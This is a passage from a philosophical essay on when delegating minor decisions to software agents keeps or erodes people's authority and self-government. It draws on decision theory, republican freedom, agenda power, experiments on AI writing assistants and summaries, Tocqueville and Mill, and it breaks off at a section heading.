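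Carter would look instead at what each man can still do. But handing over a decision, unlike a ban, need not close any option. If both men can overrule their agents at any time, they may have as many options as before while deciding very little. Taylor also distinguished freedom as having opportunities from freedom as exercising control over one's life. Self-government, as the practice of directing one's own affairs, is closer to the second. A man could therefore keep every option and yet stop governing part of his life, and neither the percentage nor the number of options would show it.

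### Minor for whom, and how many times

Under all four definitions, a decision can be minor for one person and not for another. When the council's software misfiles a letter about damp, the council loses almost nothing, but the tenant may spend another winter in a damp flat. If it costs £2 to have a clerk read the letter, that may look wasteful when *L* includes only the council's losses, but well worth doing when it includes the tenant's. Sunstein notes that some ways of simplifying one's own decisions pass the burden to other people. *L* has to include the losses of everyone a decision affects, so that the decision doesn't look minor just because the burden falls on someone else.

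Indifference has the same limitation. Stone's *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking from drawing lots, which matters when software does the picking. A shopper who doesn't care which of two soaps she gets loses nothing if her agent always takes the same brand. But the maker of the other soap loses the equal chance of a sale that a lottery would have given it.

A decision can also be rare and momentous for one person but routine for an institution. *Big Decisions* gives the example of marriage, which most people enter only once or a few times but which is common across society. Similarly, a pension provider that places 100,000 savers in a default fund may treat each account as routine administration, though each saver has a great deal of money at stake.

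Even when each choice is too minor to think about, it can be worth thinking about how to make all of them. Thinking about dinner cost the woman with the phone $2 and gained her $1 on average. If she eats out a hundred times a year, thinking about each dinner separately would cost $200 and gain her $100. But she could spend $20 worth of time once, telling her agent what she likes and how far she is willing to walk. If that brought her even half of the $100, she would come out $30 ahead.

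That calculation assumes that a hundred choices matter a hundred times as much as one. This is roughly true of dinners, since a bad one on Monday does not spoil Tuesday's, but not of invitations, because a parent who has been turned down several times may stop asking.

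## When handing over a choice keeps authority and when it gives it away

The woman who spends $20 worth of time telling her agent where she likes to eat makes one decision that shapes a hundred dinners. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit call this a *second-order decision*: a person or institution adopts a strategy in advance to avoid making choices one by one or to make them easier. They list eight such strategies, and Ruth, the physiotherapist, could use any of them to handle her invitations.

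| Strategy | How Ruth might use it | Who does the thinking, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Decline everything on a weeknight | Ruth, in advance |
| Presumption | Decline weeknights unless something unusual comes up | Ruth, mostly in advance |
| Standard | Accept a reasonable number | Ruth, partly in advance and partly each time |
| Routine | See the same friends every first Friday | Ruth, in advance |
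| Small steps | Try one meeting of a book club before joining | Ruth, a little each time |
| Picking | Toss a coin between two parties | Hardly anyone |
| Heuristic (a mental short cut) | Go if her sister is going | Ruth, very briefly |
| Delegation | Let someone else answer | The delegate, each time |

Rules suit large numbers of similar cases, but they go wrong in cases their makers did not have in mind. A restaurant that bans all dogs would turn away a police officer with a bomb-sniffing German Shepherd. A presumption leaves room for such exceptions without listing them. Delegation differs from the other seven strategies because it moves the thinking to someone else.

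If Ruth tells her agent to decline all weeknight invitations, it only has to follow her rule. If she tells it to accept a reasonable number, it has to decide what is reasonable. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit point out that delegates then adopt their own strategies for making decisions. For example, the US Congress has delegated work to both the tax authority and the labour relations board, but the tax authority prefers to write rules while the board decides case by case. Ruth's agent might see her decline three Thursday invitations and adopt a rule she never made, declining every Thursday invitation.

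They think delegation makes most sense when a decision is hard for the delegator and easy for the delegate, who may know more, be less biased or be less troubled by having to choose. A rule is better if other people need to plan around the outcome, if the delegator can easily write a good one, or if she has no delegate she can trust.

Delegating a choice can be wrong even when the delegate is competent. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit say that a parent abdicates responsibility by leaving the other parent to deal alone with their child's alcohol problem. They have similar doubts about legislators who rely on experts to make value judgements about the environment, or who pass a vague law so that an agency will take the blame for the details. By this reasoning, the town council can let software send streetlight complaints to the roads department, but it should hesitate to let software decide which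 complaints deserve a public debate. Even if the software is good, residents elected the councillors to make that decision.

### One consent for many choices

Handing over a choice is itself a choice. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) observes that many people would rather leave their health or retirement plans to an institution they trust, and might pay a good deal to do so. An employer who insists that they choose for themselves overrides their judgement about where to direct their attention. Sunstein calls this "choice-requiring paternalism", and argues that this coercive kind of paternalism is absent if people can decline to choose and take a default instead.

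His one reservation is that people learn and develop their own preferences and values by choosing, which can be a reason to choose even when someone would rather not. He also found that most people would rather choose for themselves than accept "predictive shopping", in which a seller uses data about their past choices to work out what they will want next.

Critics can object that consent given early on does not cover choices nobody foresaw. When Ruth allowed her agent to answer routine messages, she was thinking of lunch dates. If a parent writes a year later to ask what she thinks of merging two classes, and the agent sends a polite non-answer, it is hard to say she agreed to that reply.

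In *Autonomy by Default*, Sunstein defends defaults in general, because sensible settings on printers and phones leave people more attention for their pressing concerns. But he thinks some things require an explicit decision. Strong majorities in the US and several European countries disapprove of schemes that donate people's money to charity unless they opt out, and he holds that a free society cannot register people as Democrats by default. On this view, a user who tells an agent to manage her money has not agreed to any donations.

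Taken further, however, the objection would rule out leaving children with a babysitter. Parents cannot foresee everything that might happen while they are out, so they leave a phone number. Their consent covers the evening because the babysitter will ring if something odd happens and they can come home. Early consent can therefore extend to unforeseen choices if the delegate brings those choices back to the person who gave it. But the delegate has to recognise them, and an agent that mistakes the question about the two classes for a routine message will not refer it back.

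### Signing everything and deciding little

Someone can keep the right to make a decision and still have little control over it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a company's board but often little real authority over it.

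Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who investigates and makes proposals. Several courses of action look alike until someone studies them, and at least one is so bad that guessing would be worse than doing nothing. The principal finds out which course is best for her with probability *E*, and the agent finds out which one it prefers with probability *e*. The principal's best course is worth *B* to her, and the agent's favourite is worth a share *a* of that to her on average, so *a* measures how well their aims agree.

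An informed principal takes her best course and gets *B*. An uninformed one does best to accept the agent's proposal, if it has one, because *aB* is better than nothing. Leaving aside the cost of studying, she can expect

*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*a*·*B*.

The agent gets its way when it is informed and she is not. The probability of this, (1 − *E*)·*e*, is its real authority.

Suppose the town councillors receive 200 items a month from the software, each with a proposed decision if it has found one, and can study only 40. *E*, the share they can study, is 40/200 = 0.2. If the software finds a decision for 90% of items, *e* is 0.9 and its real authority is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. It effectively decides 72% of the items, even though the council signs all of them. If the council hands over 150 items outright, it can study 40 of the remaining 50. On those 50, *E* rises to 0.8 and the software's real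 authority falls to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

If the items are all alike, the council gains nothing from the handover, even though it seems to have regained control. Before the handover, it gets *B* from each of the 40 items it studies, and the software settles 90% of the other 160, which is 144 items worth *aB* each. Afterwards, the council still studies 40 items. The software settles nine of the ten that the council kept but did not study, and 135 of the 150 it gave away, again 144 in total. The total value is 40*B* + 144*aB* both times.

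The council gains only if it hands over the right items. Suppose 150 of the items are routine, such as choosing which crew mends a streetlight. A good decision on each is worth 1 point, and the software's choice is as good as the council's (*a* = 1). The other 50 are important, such as deciding whether damp in one building needs an inquiry. A good decision on each is worth 10 points, and the software's choice is worth half as much as the council's (*a* = 0.5).

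| What the council does | Total value in points |
|---|---|
| Spreads its attention evenly over all 200 items | 418 |
| Hands over the 150 routine items | 580 |
| Hands over the 50 weighty items and 100 routine ones | 364 |

When the council studies an item instead of relying on the software, it gains (1 − *e*·*a*)·*B*, which is 0.1 points for a routine item and 5.5 for a weighty one. If it spreads its attention evenly, it studies 30 routine items and 10 weighty ones. Handing over the routine items lets it study 30 more weighty ones instead, which adds 30 × 5.4 = 162 points. If it hands over the weighty items, it no longer studies those 10 and loses 54 points.

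The result depends on *a* as well as on the stakes. If the software chose as well as the council on weighty items, studying such an item would gain only 1 point instead of 5.5, and it would matter much less which items the council kept.

The council could also earn the 580 points without giving up any formal authority, by studying 40 weighty items and signing the routine ones unread. Aghion and Tirole's main reason for giving up formal authority is that a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. Software does not reduce its effort for this reason, so the council has less reason to make its handover irrevocable. However, signing items unread may mislead residents into believing that a councillor considered them, a harm the model leaves out.

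Both *a* and *E* are harder to know in practice than in the example. To learn how good the software's choices are, the council must study a random sample of the items it would otherwise skip, perhaps ten a month. If the software also writes the summaries that councillors study, they may feel well informed while knowing only what it selected for them.

### A delegate that never misuses its power

In the model, an agent that always finds the principal's best course could decide everything without making her worse off. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that she had still lost some freedom. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) identifies freedom with *non-domination*, which means not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. The usual example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do whatever he wants. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he acts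 only with his master's permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) describes this as a condition in which a person's welfare depends on someone else's decision and she has no recourse against it through force, the law or mutual friends.

On this account, a delegate that has never misused its power still dominates a person who cannot check or dismiss it. When a court puts a guardian in charge of a man's money, the man becomes less free, even if the guardian invests it perfectly and leaves him better off.

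A thermostat has no will and does not dominate a household, but this idea can still apply to software. The owners and managers of the company behind a personal agent can change how it ranks shops or whose messages it puts first. A user who could neither notice such a change nor leave would be subject to their will, even if they never made one.

Critics of Pettit argue that his standard is impossible to meet, because enough of a person's fellow citizens could always band together against her, so she would never be free. His defenders can answer that domination comes in degrees, depending on how easily others could use their power and what she could do about it. This answer is easy to apply to delegation, because people can often say how long it would take to dismiss a delegate and how much it would cost.

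Someone who rejects Pettit's theory still has a practical reason to want the power to dismiss an agent. Ruth's agent may suit her perfectly this year, but the company that provides it could be sold, or she might come to want more evenings with other people. In the model, *a* can fall, and the right to dismiss the agent protects her if it does.

Pettit's account also draws attention to people who never delegated anything. The tenant with damp walls cannot dismiss the council's software, and even if the council can do so whenever it likes, that is little help to her. Unless she can challenge how the council handled her letter, she depends on a decision against which she has no recourse.

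### What it takes to keep authority

These arguments suggest four conditions under which a person who delegates keeps her authority. First, she has to set the standard by which the delegate chooses, because otherwise the choice depends on whatever standard the delegate's maker built in. The couple who tell their florist to spend under £400 and avoid lilies have done this, at least for the things they care about.

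She also has to see enough of the results, including what the delegate turned down or left out, to tell whether it is meeting her standard. Otherwise she can't estimate *a* or distinguish between a delegate that follows her wishes and one that drifts away from them.

The third condition is that the delegator can override particular decisions. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe a range of arrangements, from a delegate with full authority to one who only gives advice. They note that the delegator may not need to intervene often, since it can be enough for the delegate to know that she could. That works on a human delegate who wants to keep the job, but with software she may have to correct the decisions herself.

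Ruth need not use this power all the time. Aghion and Tirole distinguish a superior who rubber-stamps proposals because she knows too little to judge them from one who steps in only when the matter is important. If Ruth sees that her agent has bought a detergent she slightly dislikes and lets it go, she is saving her authority for more important matters. If she approves forty replies without reading them, she doesn't know whether any of them was important.

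Finally, the principal has to be able to take the task back at a cost she can bear. Aghion and Tirole analyse an arrangement in which the agent acts without asking, and the principal reviews the result afterwards and can stop it at some cost. She will step in only when the harm is greater than that cost, so the agent can do harm up to that amount without being stopped. Suppose the council let its clerk go when it bought the software, and hiring and training a new one would cost £30,000. If misfiled letters do £10,000 of harm a year, going back would take three years to pay for itself, and councillors who face an election in two may put up with the harm.

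Ruth's detergent meets all four conditions. Her messages roughly meet three, since she has told the agent how she likes to reply and can correct it or switch it off in a minute. But she does not see that the other parents have stopped asking her, so nothing prompts her to use those powers. The council has the same problem with the damp, and if the clerk is gone, it also fails the last condition.

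A parent who leaves a child's alcohol problem to the other parent could meet all four conditions and still be abdicating responsibility. The conditions test whether someone has kept her authority, not whether she should have delegated.

### What people will pay to decide for themselves

People may want to keep decisions because they expect better results, or because they value deciding for its own sake. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes an experiment that separates the two motives. Participants first showed on what terms they would give up control of a decision. They then valued the possible payoffs from keeping control and from delegating, presented as plain lotteries. A participant who had insisted on control even when she valued the delegation lottery more was giving up money to stay in charge. The large majority placed some value on the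 right to decide in itself.

Buffat and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and confirmed the result for individuals, according to FORRT's *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, an entry in an atlas of replications. They also tested teams and found that those that reached decisions smoothly often placed no measurable value on the right to decide, while those that argued valued it highly.

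Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose*, used a simpler method with 1,422 people online. Each person first chose ten times between two lotteries, one of which changed each round, so that the researchers could estimate when she was indifferent between them. They then offered her a pair she seemed to value equally and asked what she would pay to choose between them herself instead of letting another person choose. Participants had nothing to gain by choosing, yet 53.8% would pay to do it, on average 14% of the lottery's value. Another 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose.

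So people can be indifferent between two options and still care who picks. But some would pay to avoid choosing, which supports Sunstein's view that forcing everyone to choose would burden some people. When the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person, the average premium people would pay to decide for themselves fell by half. In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel measured several motives separately and concluded that most people value the right to decide because they dislike interference by others, not because they enjoy freedom of choice or power. This may explain the drop, since a coin cannot interfere as a person can. These results do not settle how people would feel about an AI agent, which is neither a coin nor a person.

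People who want to keep control also often give it up to avoid the effort of choosing. Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025), in *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, gave people 18 small investment problems. They could pay 25 cents to have their own choice or accept a typical earlier participant's choice for free. When the researchers already had a person's choice on file and would apply it, people gave up control 31% of the time. When people had to look at the options and choose, they gave it up 55% of the time. Even people who had already solved the same problems gave up control 46% of the time if they had to select an option again. An agent that applies preferences its user has already recorded may therefore help her keep more authority than one that keeps asking her to choose.

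Keeping control can also make the outcome worse. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three, with an AI that advised them, commented on their own proposals or, as a delegate, traded for them. More people preferred the advisor (44%) than the delegate (19%), but groups earned significantly more only when they could use the delegate. With the other two, people changed or ignored good suggestions. However, the experimenters had told each player what every chip was worth to her, so the AI did not have to guess what she wanted. The result is a good reason to delegate when a person's wants are that clear, but a weaker one when the delegate might get them wrong, as Ruth's agent might.

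These experiments involved small sums, and Freundt and colleagues warn that the value people put on choosing may depend heavily on the context. That value need not rise steadily with the stakes. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit observe that people sometimes try to avoid a decision because so much depends on it.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI, covering 45 everyday tasks in nine areas of life. People were less willing to automate tasks in physical health, mental health and professional work, and activities they thought automation would make less fulfilling. In their own words, many wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. The survey cannot separate the value people place on deciding from their concern about results.

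They were more willing to hand over travel and communication. Travellers soon notice a bad choice because they have to catch the flight, but a badly judged reply, like those Ruth's agent might send, may go unnoticed for longer.

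## Small choices that shape larger ones

Software that sorts a town council's letters can keep a building off the council's agenda by filing the tenants' complaints about damp under "repairs", even though the software has no vote. This is *agenda power*, which is control over which options, facts or questions reach the person who decides.

Political scientists took up this kind of power in the early 1960s, in an argument about the American city of New Haven. Robert Dahl had studied who got their way in the city's main disputes. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite was in control. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that this method misses the disputes that never start. For example, a citizens' commission had never vetoed the mayor's proposals. Dahl took this as a sign that the commission was weak, but the mayor may have proposed only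 what he expected it to accept.

Bachrach and Baratz, as quoted by the online course provider FutureLearn, wrote that anyone who "consciously or unconsciously" raises barriers to "the public airing of policy conflicts" has power. A year later, their paper *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) used the term "nondecision-making" for the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues.

The word "unconsciously" lets the idea cover software, which need not intend anything, but it also makes the idea very broad. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that Bachrach and Baratz had not distinguished covert control from a general bias in how a community handles its affairs. These need different remedies. Residents should look for a culprit if the landlord's friend on the council arranged for the letters to go under "repairs", but the council needs better headings if the current ones simply copy the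 names of its departments.

Agenda power can also settle a result when nothing is hidden. Suppose three councillors have money for one project and rank the options like this:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Library | Playground | Bus shelter |
| Bell | Playground | Bus shelter | Library |
| Clarke | Bus shelter | Library | Playground |

They vote on two projects, and the winner then faces the third. If they start with the library and the playground, the library wins with the votes of Ahmed and Clarke, and then loses to the bus shelter. If they start with the playground and the bus shelter, the playground wins and then loses to the library. If they start with the bus shelter and the library, the bus shelter wins and then loses to the playground. Whoever sets the order can get any of the three projects chosen by keeping it until last.

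Tactical voting does not remove this power. When the bus shelter is voted on last, Ahmed, who likes it least, can keep it out by voting for the playground in the first round. The playground then wins, so the order still determines the result, but whoever sets it has to anticipate tactical votes.

The trick works only because the majority's preferences form a cycle. If one project would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote, councillors who vote honestly will choose it whatever the order of the votes, and an opponent can stop it only by keeping it off the ballot. Leaving a project out is also harder to notice, since councillors can see the order of votes but not a motion that nobody proposed.

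Filing one letter seems minor, but it can be an *authority-bearing decision*, one that settles which other choices will be available, what standard people will use to make them, or who will make them. The cost test for minor decisions easily misses this because the loss appears later, in a decision that someone else makes or never gets to make.

### Leaving the final decision to a person

Organisations that automate these earlier steps often promise that a human will make the final decision. RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* describes this practice in New Zealand's parliament, where each committee decides whether to use AI on public submissions about a bill. An official from the Office of the Clerk told RNZ that people should ultimately decide, but that AI could quickly flag irrelevant or defamatory submissions. But deciding that a submission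 is irrelevant requires a judgement about what the bill covers, and a committee that reads only the remaining submissions has already accepted that judgement.

The blogger benjosaur works on government software and has to ensure that decisions are not delegated to AI. In the May 2026 essay *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur tests that promise on two cases.

In the first case, a friend called Ann mentions her birthday, and the author tells an AI agent to remember it. Two weeks later the agent says that it is Ann's birthday and that he should wish her well. He does, and Ann is delighted until he admits that his agent told him to. Most people would not mind a calendar reminder, though, and he could have typed "You should message her" into the calendar himself. He chose to record the date and he sent the message, so the decision was still his, and the agent only reminded him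 of it.

The second case is a public consultation, in which a government asks for views on a proposed law and receives many replies. Someone has to sort them by theme, and careful people can disagree about a reply's main point. The themes shape the account that ministers read, and that account affects which policies look reasonable to them, so the sorting narrows their choice before they make it. Benjosaur concludes that such a decision is no longer fully human, much as the EU's highest court looked beyond the lender's final decision in a 2023 ruling on credit scores.

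In the first case the agent only carries out a choice, but sorting the replies requires it to make many. The birthday reminder would also involve a choice if the agent picked which friends to mention. The user would still write every message himself, but he might lose touch with the friends the agent left out.

AI summaries can leave things out or change how a text is framed. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 opinions on tariff policy, after asking participants whether they thought their view was in the minority. The summaries represented minority opinions less well, which the researchers attribute to how few there were. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed a text's framing, for example from positive to neutral, in 14.5% to 16% of summaries, and one did so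 in 34.5%. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

### What changes when one system filters for everyone

Defenders of automation can reply that clerks and advisers have always filtered what decision-makers see. Benjosaur concedes in a footnote that different people would draw different conclusions from the same replies, so a changed outcome does not prove that anyone has lost control.

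Human officials could also be arbitrary. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how Dutch officials awarded student grants before they had computers. The officials once gave a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

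Mistakes made by many people combine differently from mistakes made by one program. Suppose twelve tenants write to the council about damp, and anyone reading a letter has an even chance of missing that the problem affects the whole building. If twelve clerks read one letter each and err independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5¹², or 1 in 4,096. If one program reads all twelve letters and treats them alike, the chance is 1 in 2. Both arrangements miss the problem in half the letters on average, but the program is about 2,000 times as likely to leave the councillors unaware of it.

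A small town with a single clerk has the same weakness, but the next town has a different clerk, who may notice what the first one missed. If three hundred councils buy the same program, all of them may overlook the complaint. But once someone finds the mistake, a single correction can fix it everywhere, which is easier than retraining three hundred clerks.

Whoever designs the program has the power to make that correction. Bovens and Zouridis trace how designers gained this power in the Dutch grants office. Officials there used to have wide *discretion*, the freedom to judge individual cases within the rules. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were doing. In the mid-1960s the office installed computers, which at first stored records and printed decisions. As the computers gradually took over more of the work, the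 office had to turn more of its judgements into fixed criteria.

Bovens and Zouridis call the end result a "system-level bureaucracy", in which software handles nearly all the cases and the key people are the analysts and designers who build it. Someone still has to decide what the system will accept as proof of a shopkeeper's income, but now decides once for all shopkeepers, perhaps without meeting any of them, and the decision may feel like a detail of a form.

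This is an improvement for a girl who can sew, since no official can cut her grant on a whim. Bovens and Zouridis think computers now apply the law almost perfectly, but they worry about who controls the designers' discretion and how people with unusual cases will get a fair hearing. An unfair rule in the software harms every student it applies to, not just those who come to one official's desk.

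OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes a government project in which AI helped summarise consultation replies while staff still read and checked every one. This protects the people who replied as long as staff can judge the replies independently after seeing the AI's summaries.

### How suggestions affect the people who accept or reject them

Experiments with writing assistants give some reason to think that small choices left to a machine can shape larger ones. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided, and the rest had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as those without one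 to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

Their opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The shift is small by the usual standard (*d* = 0.22), but a ten-point difference could decide a referendum. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced.

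*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later pair of experiments in which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested some possible explanations. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those given biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the information in them cannot fully explain the shift. The convenience of accepting ready-made text cannot fully explain it either, because opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

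The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about topics such as the death penalty and fracking. The views of those who wrote with the AI moved towards its position, while the control group's did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but "nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

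Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how writing assistants influence writers. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Many writers stopped asking themselves what they thought and instead asked whether they agreed with the assistant's suggestion. They felt in control because they could reject anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered. One participant found the assistant too positive about social media and began arguing against its points, so it still influenced the topic. Bhat and colleagues call such tools agenda-setting technologies.

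In the same logs, suggestions did not seem to free much attention. People took about 31% of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5% sooner, because they spent time reading and judging what it offered.

In all these experiments, the researchers made the assistant one-sided on purpose and measured opinions soon after the writing. The shift may fade within weeks. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary models without giving them a side to argue. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion.

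Writers edited the AI version of their paragraph only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. The AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme on 100-point scales. Writers generally disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme. But in a follow-up with 669 people, warnings about such effects did not reliably change how often they edited the AI text or preferred it.

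Some of these changes may have corrected false impressions, since a hesitant writer can sound less sure than she is. About half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better than their own words had. But the AI versions also made writers seem more alike, and the three models changed readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure. A council that receives letters written with AI may therefore think its residents agree more than they do, even if they used different products.

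### Summaries, rankings and what people see first

The order in which information appeared influenced people before AI summaries existed. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) reviews research in which people chose search results by position instead of relevance, and answered questions less accurately when the results favoured wrong information.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four disputed health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries moved people's attitudes towards the side they stressed by a *d* of about 0.25, and somewhat more if they were at the top of the page instead of the middle. Their position made no significant difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Summaries that stressed benefits improved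 attitudes without significantly changing those intentions or policy views.

People who have already made up their minds can still be swayed, though less easily. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces was more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer about 33% of the time.

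In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, each with a set of customer reviews and an AI summary, each of which could be positive or negative, and varied whether the summary came before or after the reviews. By their estimates, a summary moved people's attitude to a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale if it came first, but only about 0.4 if they had already read the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes affected them more.

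If this also holds for letters to a council, a councillor could reduce the software's influence on her judgement by reading some of the letters before its summary. Suppose the software has filed the tenants' twelve letters with two hundred others, and she reads twenty at random. She has about a 71% chance of seeing at least one letter about damp in the building, but only about a 32% chance of seeing two or more, the minimum she would need to suspect that the tenants share a problem.

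## The argument that dependence in small matters destroys self-government

A councillor who reads some of the letters herself learns more about the town and gets practice in judging what residents need. Alexis de Tocqueville, a French magistrate who toured the United States in the early 1830s, thought such practice keeps a people free. He gave his reasons near the end of *Democracy in America*, in the 1840 chapter *What Sort of Despotism Democratic Nations Have to Fear*.

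Tocqueville wrote that Roman emperors could take a man's property or life on a whim but had little control over the details of private life. Their tyranny fell hard on a few people and did not reach the rest. He expected despotism in a democratic country to be milder and to reach much further. Its rulers would be guardians who keep people safe, supply their needs, arrange their pleasures, direct their businesses and regulate inheritance. Parents do much of this for a child in order to raise an adult, but these rulers would keep people in "perpetual childhood". They would cover society with a network of small, complicated, uniform rules that would seldom force people to act but would constantly hold them back.

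Tocqueville thought it especially dangerous to take away people's freedom in the minor details of life. He said he would be inclined to think freedom "less necessary in great things than in little ones", if people could be sure of having one without the other. His wording suggests that he doubted they could, so he was not proposing that people give up the vote in return for freedom in daily life.

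### The steps of the argument

His reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. Small matters come up every day and involve everyone, while great ones come up rarely and involve few people.
2. People keep their will and judgement in working order by using them.
3. So people who never decide small things gradually lose the ability to decide large ones.
4. Choosing a government is a large decision.
5. So people whose government manages everything else will lose the ability to choose it well, and elections cannot rescue them.

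The first step is easy to accept. Someone who makes ten small decisions a day makes about 18,000 between elections held five years apart.

For the second step, Tocqueville describes two ways the will weakens. Rules that constantly obstruct people can wear them down until they stop trying, and a guardian who does everything for them leaves them little to decide. A baker might give up on improving his shop because officials keep refusing him permission, or because they always improve it for him first. Because a personal agent mostly does what its user asks, it rarely obstructs her, so only the second danger, disuse of the will, applies.

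The third step is a factual claim that practice in one kind of decision prepares people for another. The chapter offers little evidence for it. Tocqueville mostly says he finds it hard to conceive how people who have given up the habit of self-government could choose their rulers well.

His "little things" were also larger than the phrase suggests. Running a business and dividing an inheritance are little compared with governing France, but few people would call them too minor to be worth thinking about. His argument therefore applies much more strongly to an agent that manages someone's work or dealings with neighbours than to one that buys detergent.

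### Why choosing the guardian is no cure

Tocqueville thought that people in democracies want both to be led and to remain free. They try to satisfy both wishes by electing their guardian, and console themselves that they chose him. Tocqueville objected that they still have to obey, and being forced to obey mattered more to him than whom he had to obey. He also thought that a brief, rare vote would not stop people from losing the ability to think and act for themselves.

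He granted that an elected guardian is far better than an unaccountable one, because citizens get some return for the independence they give up. But he found it absurd for a country to judge its people unfit to manage minor affairs, which take only good sense, and then trust them to choose the government. He predicted that this arrangement would not last, and that the nation would either create freer institutions or submit to a single master.

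That prediction has not held up well everywhere. Sweden has combined an extensive welfare state with free elections for generations. Tocqueville's defenders can reply that Swedes have kept practising self-government in their municipalities, unions and clubs, which he would have approved of. But in that case, a state can manage a good deal of people's lives without destroying their ability to vote, as long as they practise self-government elsewhere.

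### Mill's good despot

Twenty-one years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill attacked the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. For the sake of argument, he assumed that the despot would provide good laws, honest officials and fair taxes. He noted that this was a lot to assume, since such a ruler would have to know what every branch of administration was doing in every district and supervise it all in a 24-hour day.

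Even under a good despot, Mill thought, one man of superhuman energy would be managing "a mentally passive people". Few people think hard about a question when their thoughts won't affect the answer. Someone with nothing to do for her country will stop caring about it. Mill concluded that in a civilised country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it saps people's energy more thoroughly. In his view, Augustus's mild rule left the Romans without enough spirit to rebel against Tiberius, who was worse.

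Mill and Tocqueville differ about where the damage starts. Mill assumed that families under a good despot would still run their own daily business, and so keep some practical ability. They would lose their knowledge of public affairs and any interest in them. But he also thought a good despot tends to interfere in private business, unlike a bad one, who may leave people alone once he has his own pleasures. Mill's example was Colbert, the French minister who issued regulations on which processes manufacturers had to use.

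In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use, and that people use them only when they make a choice. A man who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no ability except imitation, whereas one who chooses his own needs observation, judgement and the firmness to stick to his decision. Mill admitted that the first man might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asked what he would be worth as a human being. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers, and thought that exchanging people for them would be a great loss.

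A plan of life is a much bigger matter than a shopping list. *Mill on Autonomy* reads Mill's ideal as the development of a person's powers as a whole, which involves more than making a choice on each occasion. On this reading, a woman who leaves her shopping to an agent so that she can train as a nurse loses nothing that Mill cared about, though she would if she also let the agent pick her career.

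Mill imagined a despot who holds his power in reserve and lets the people run public business as if they governed themselves. He thought this would remove a considerable part of the harm of despotism, although the people would know that the ruler could take their freedom back. The user of a software agent is in the reverse position, since she holds the power in reserve while the software runs her affairs. If Mill is right that people develop by doing things, her right to overrule the agent keeps her in charge but does little to develop her abilities.

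### From a state to an assistant

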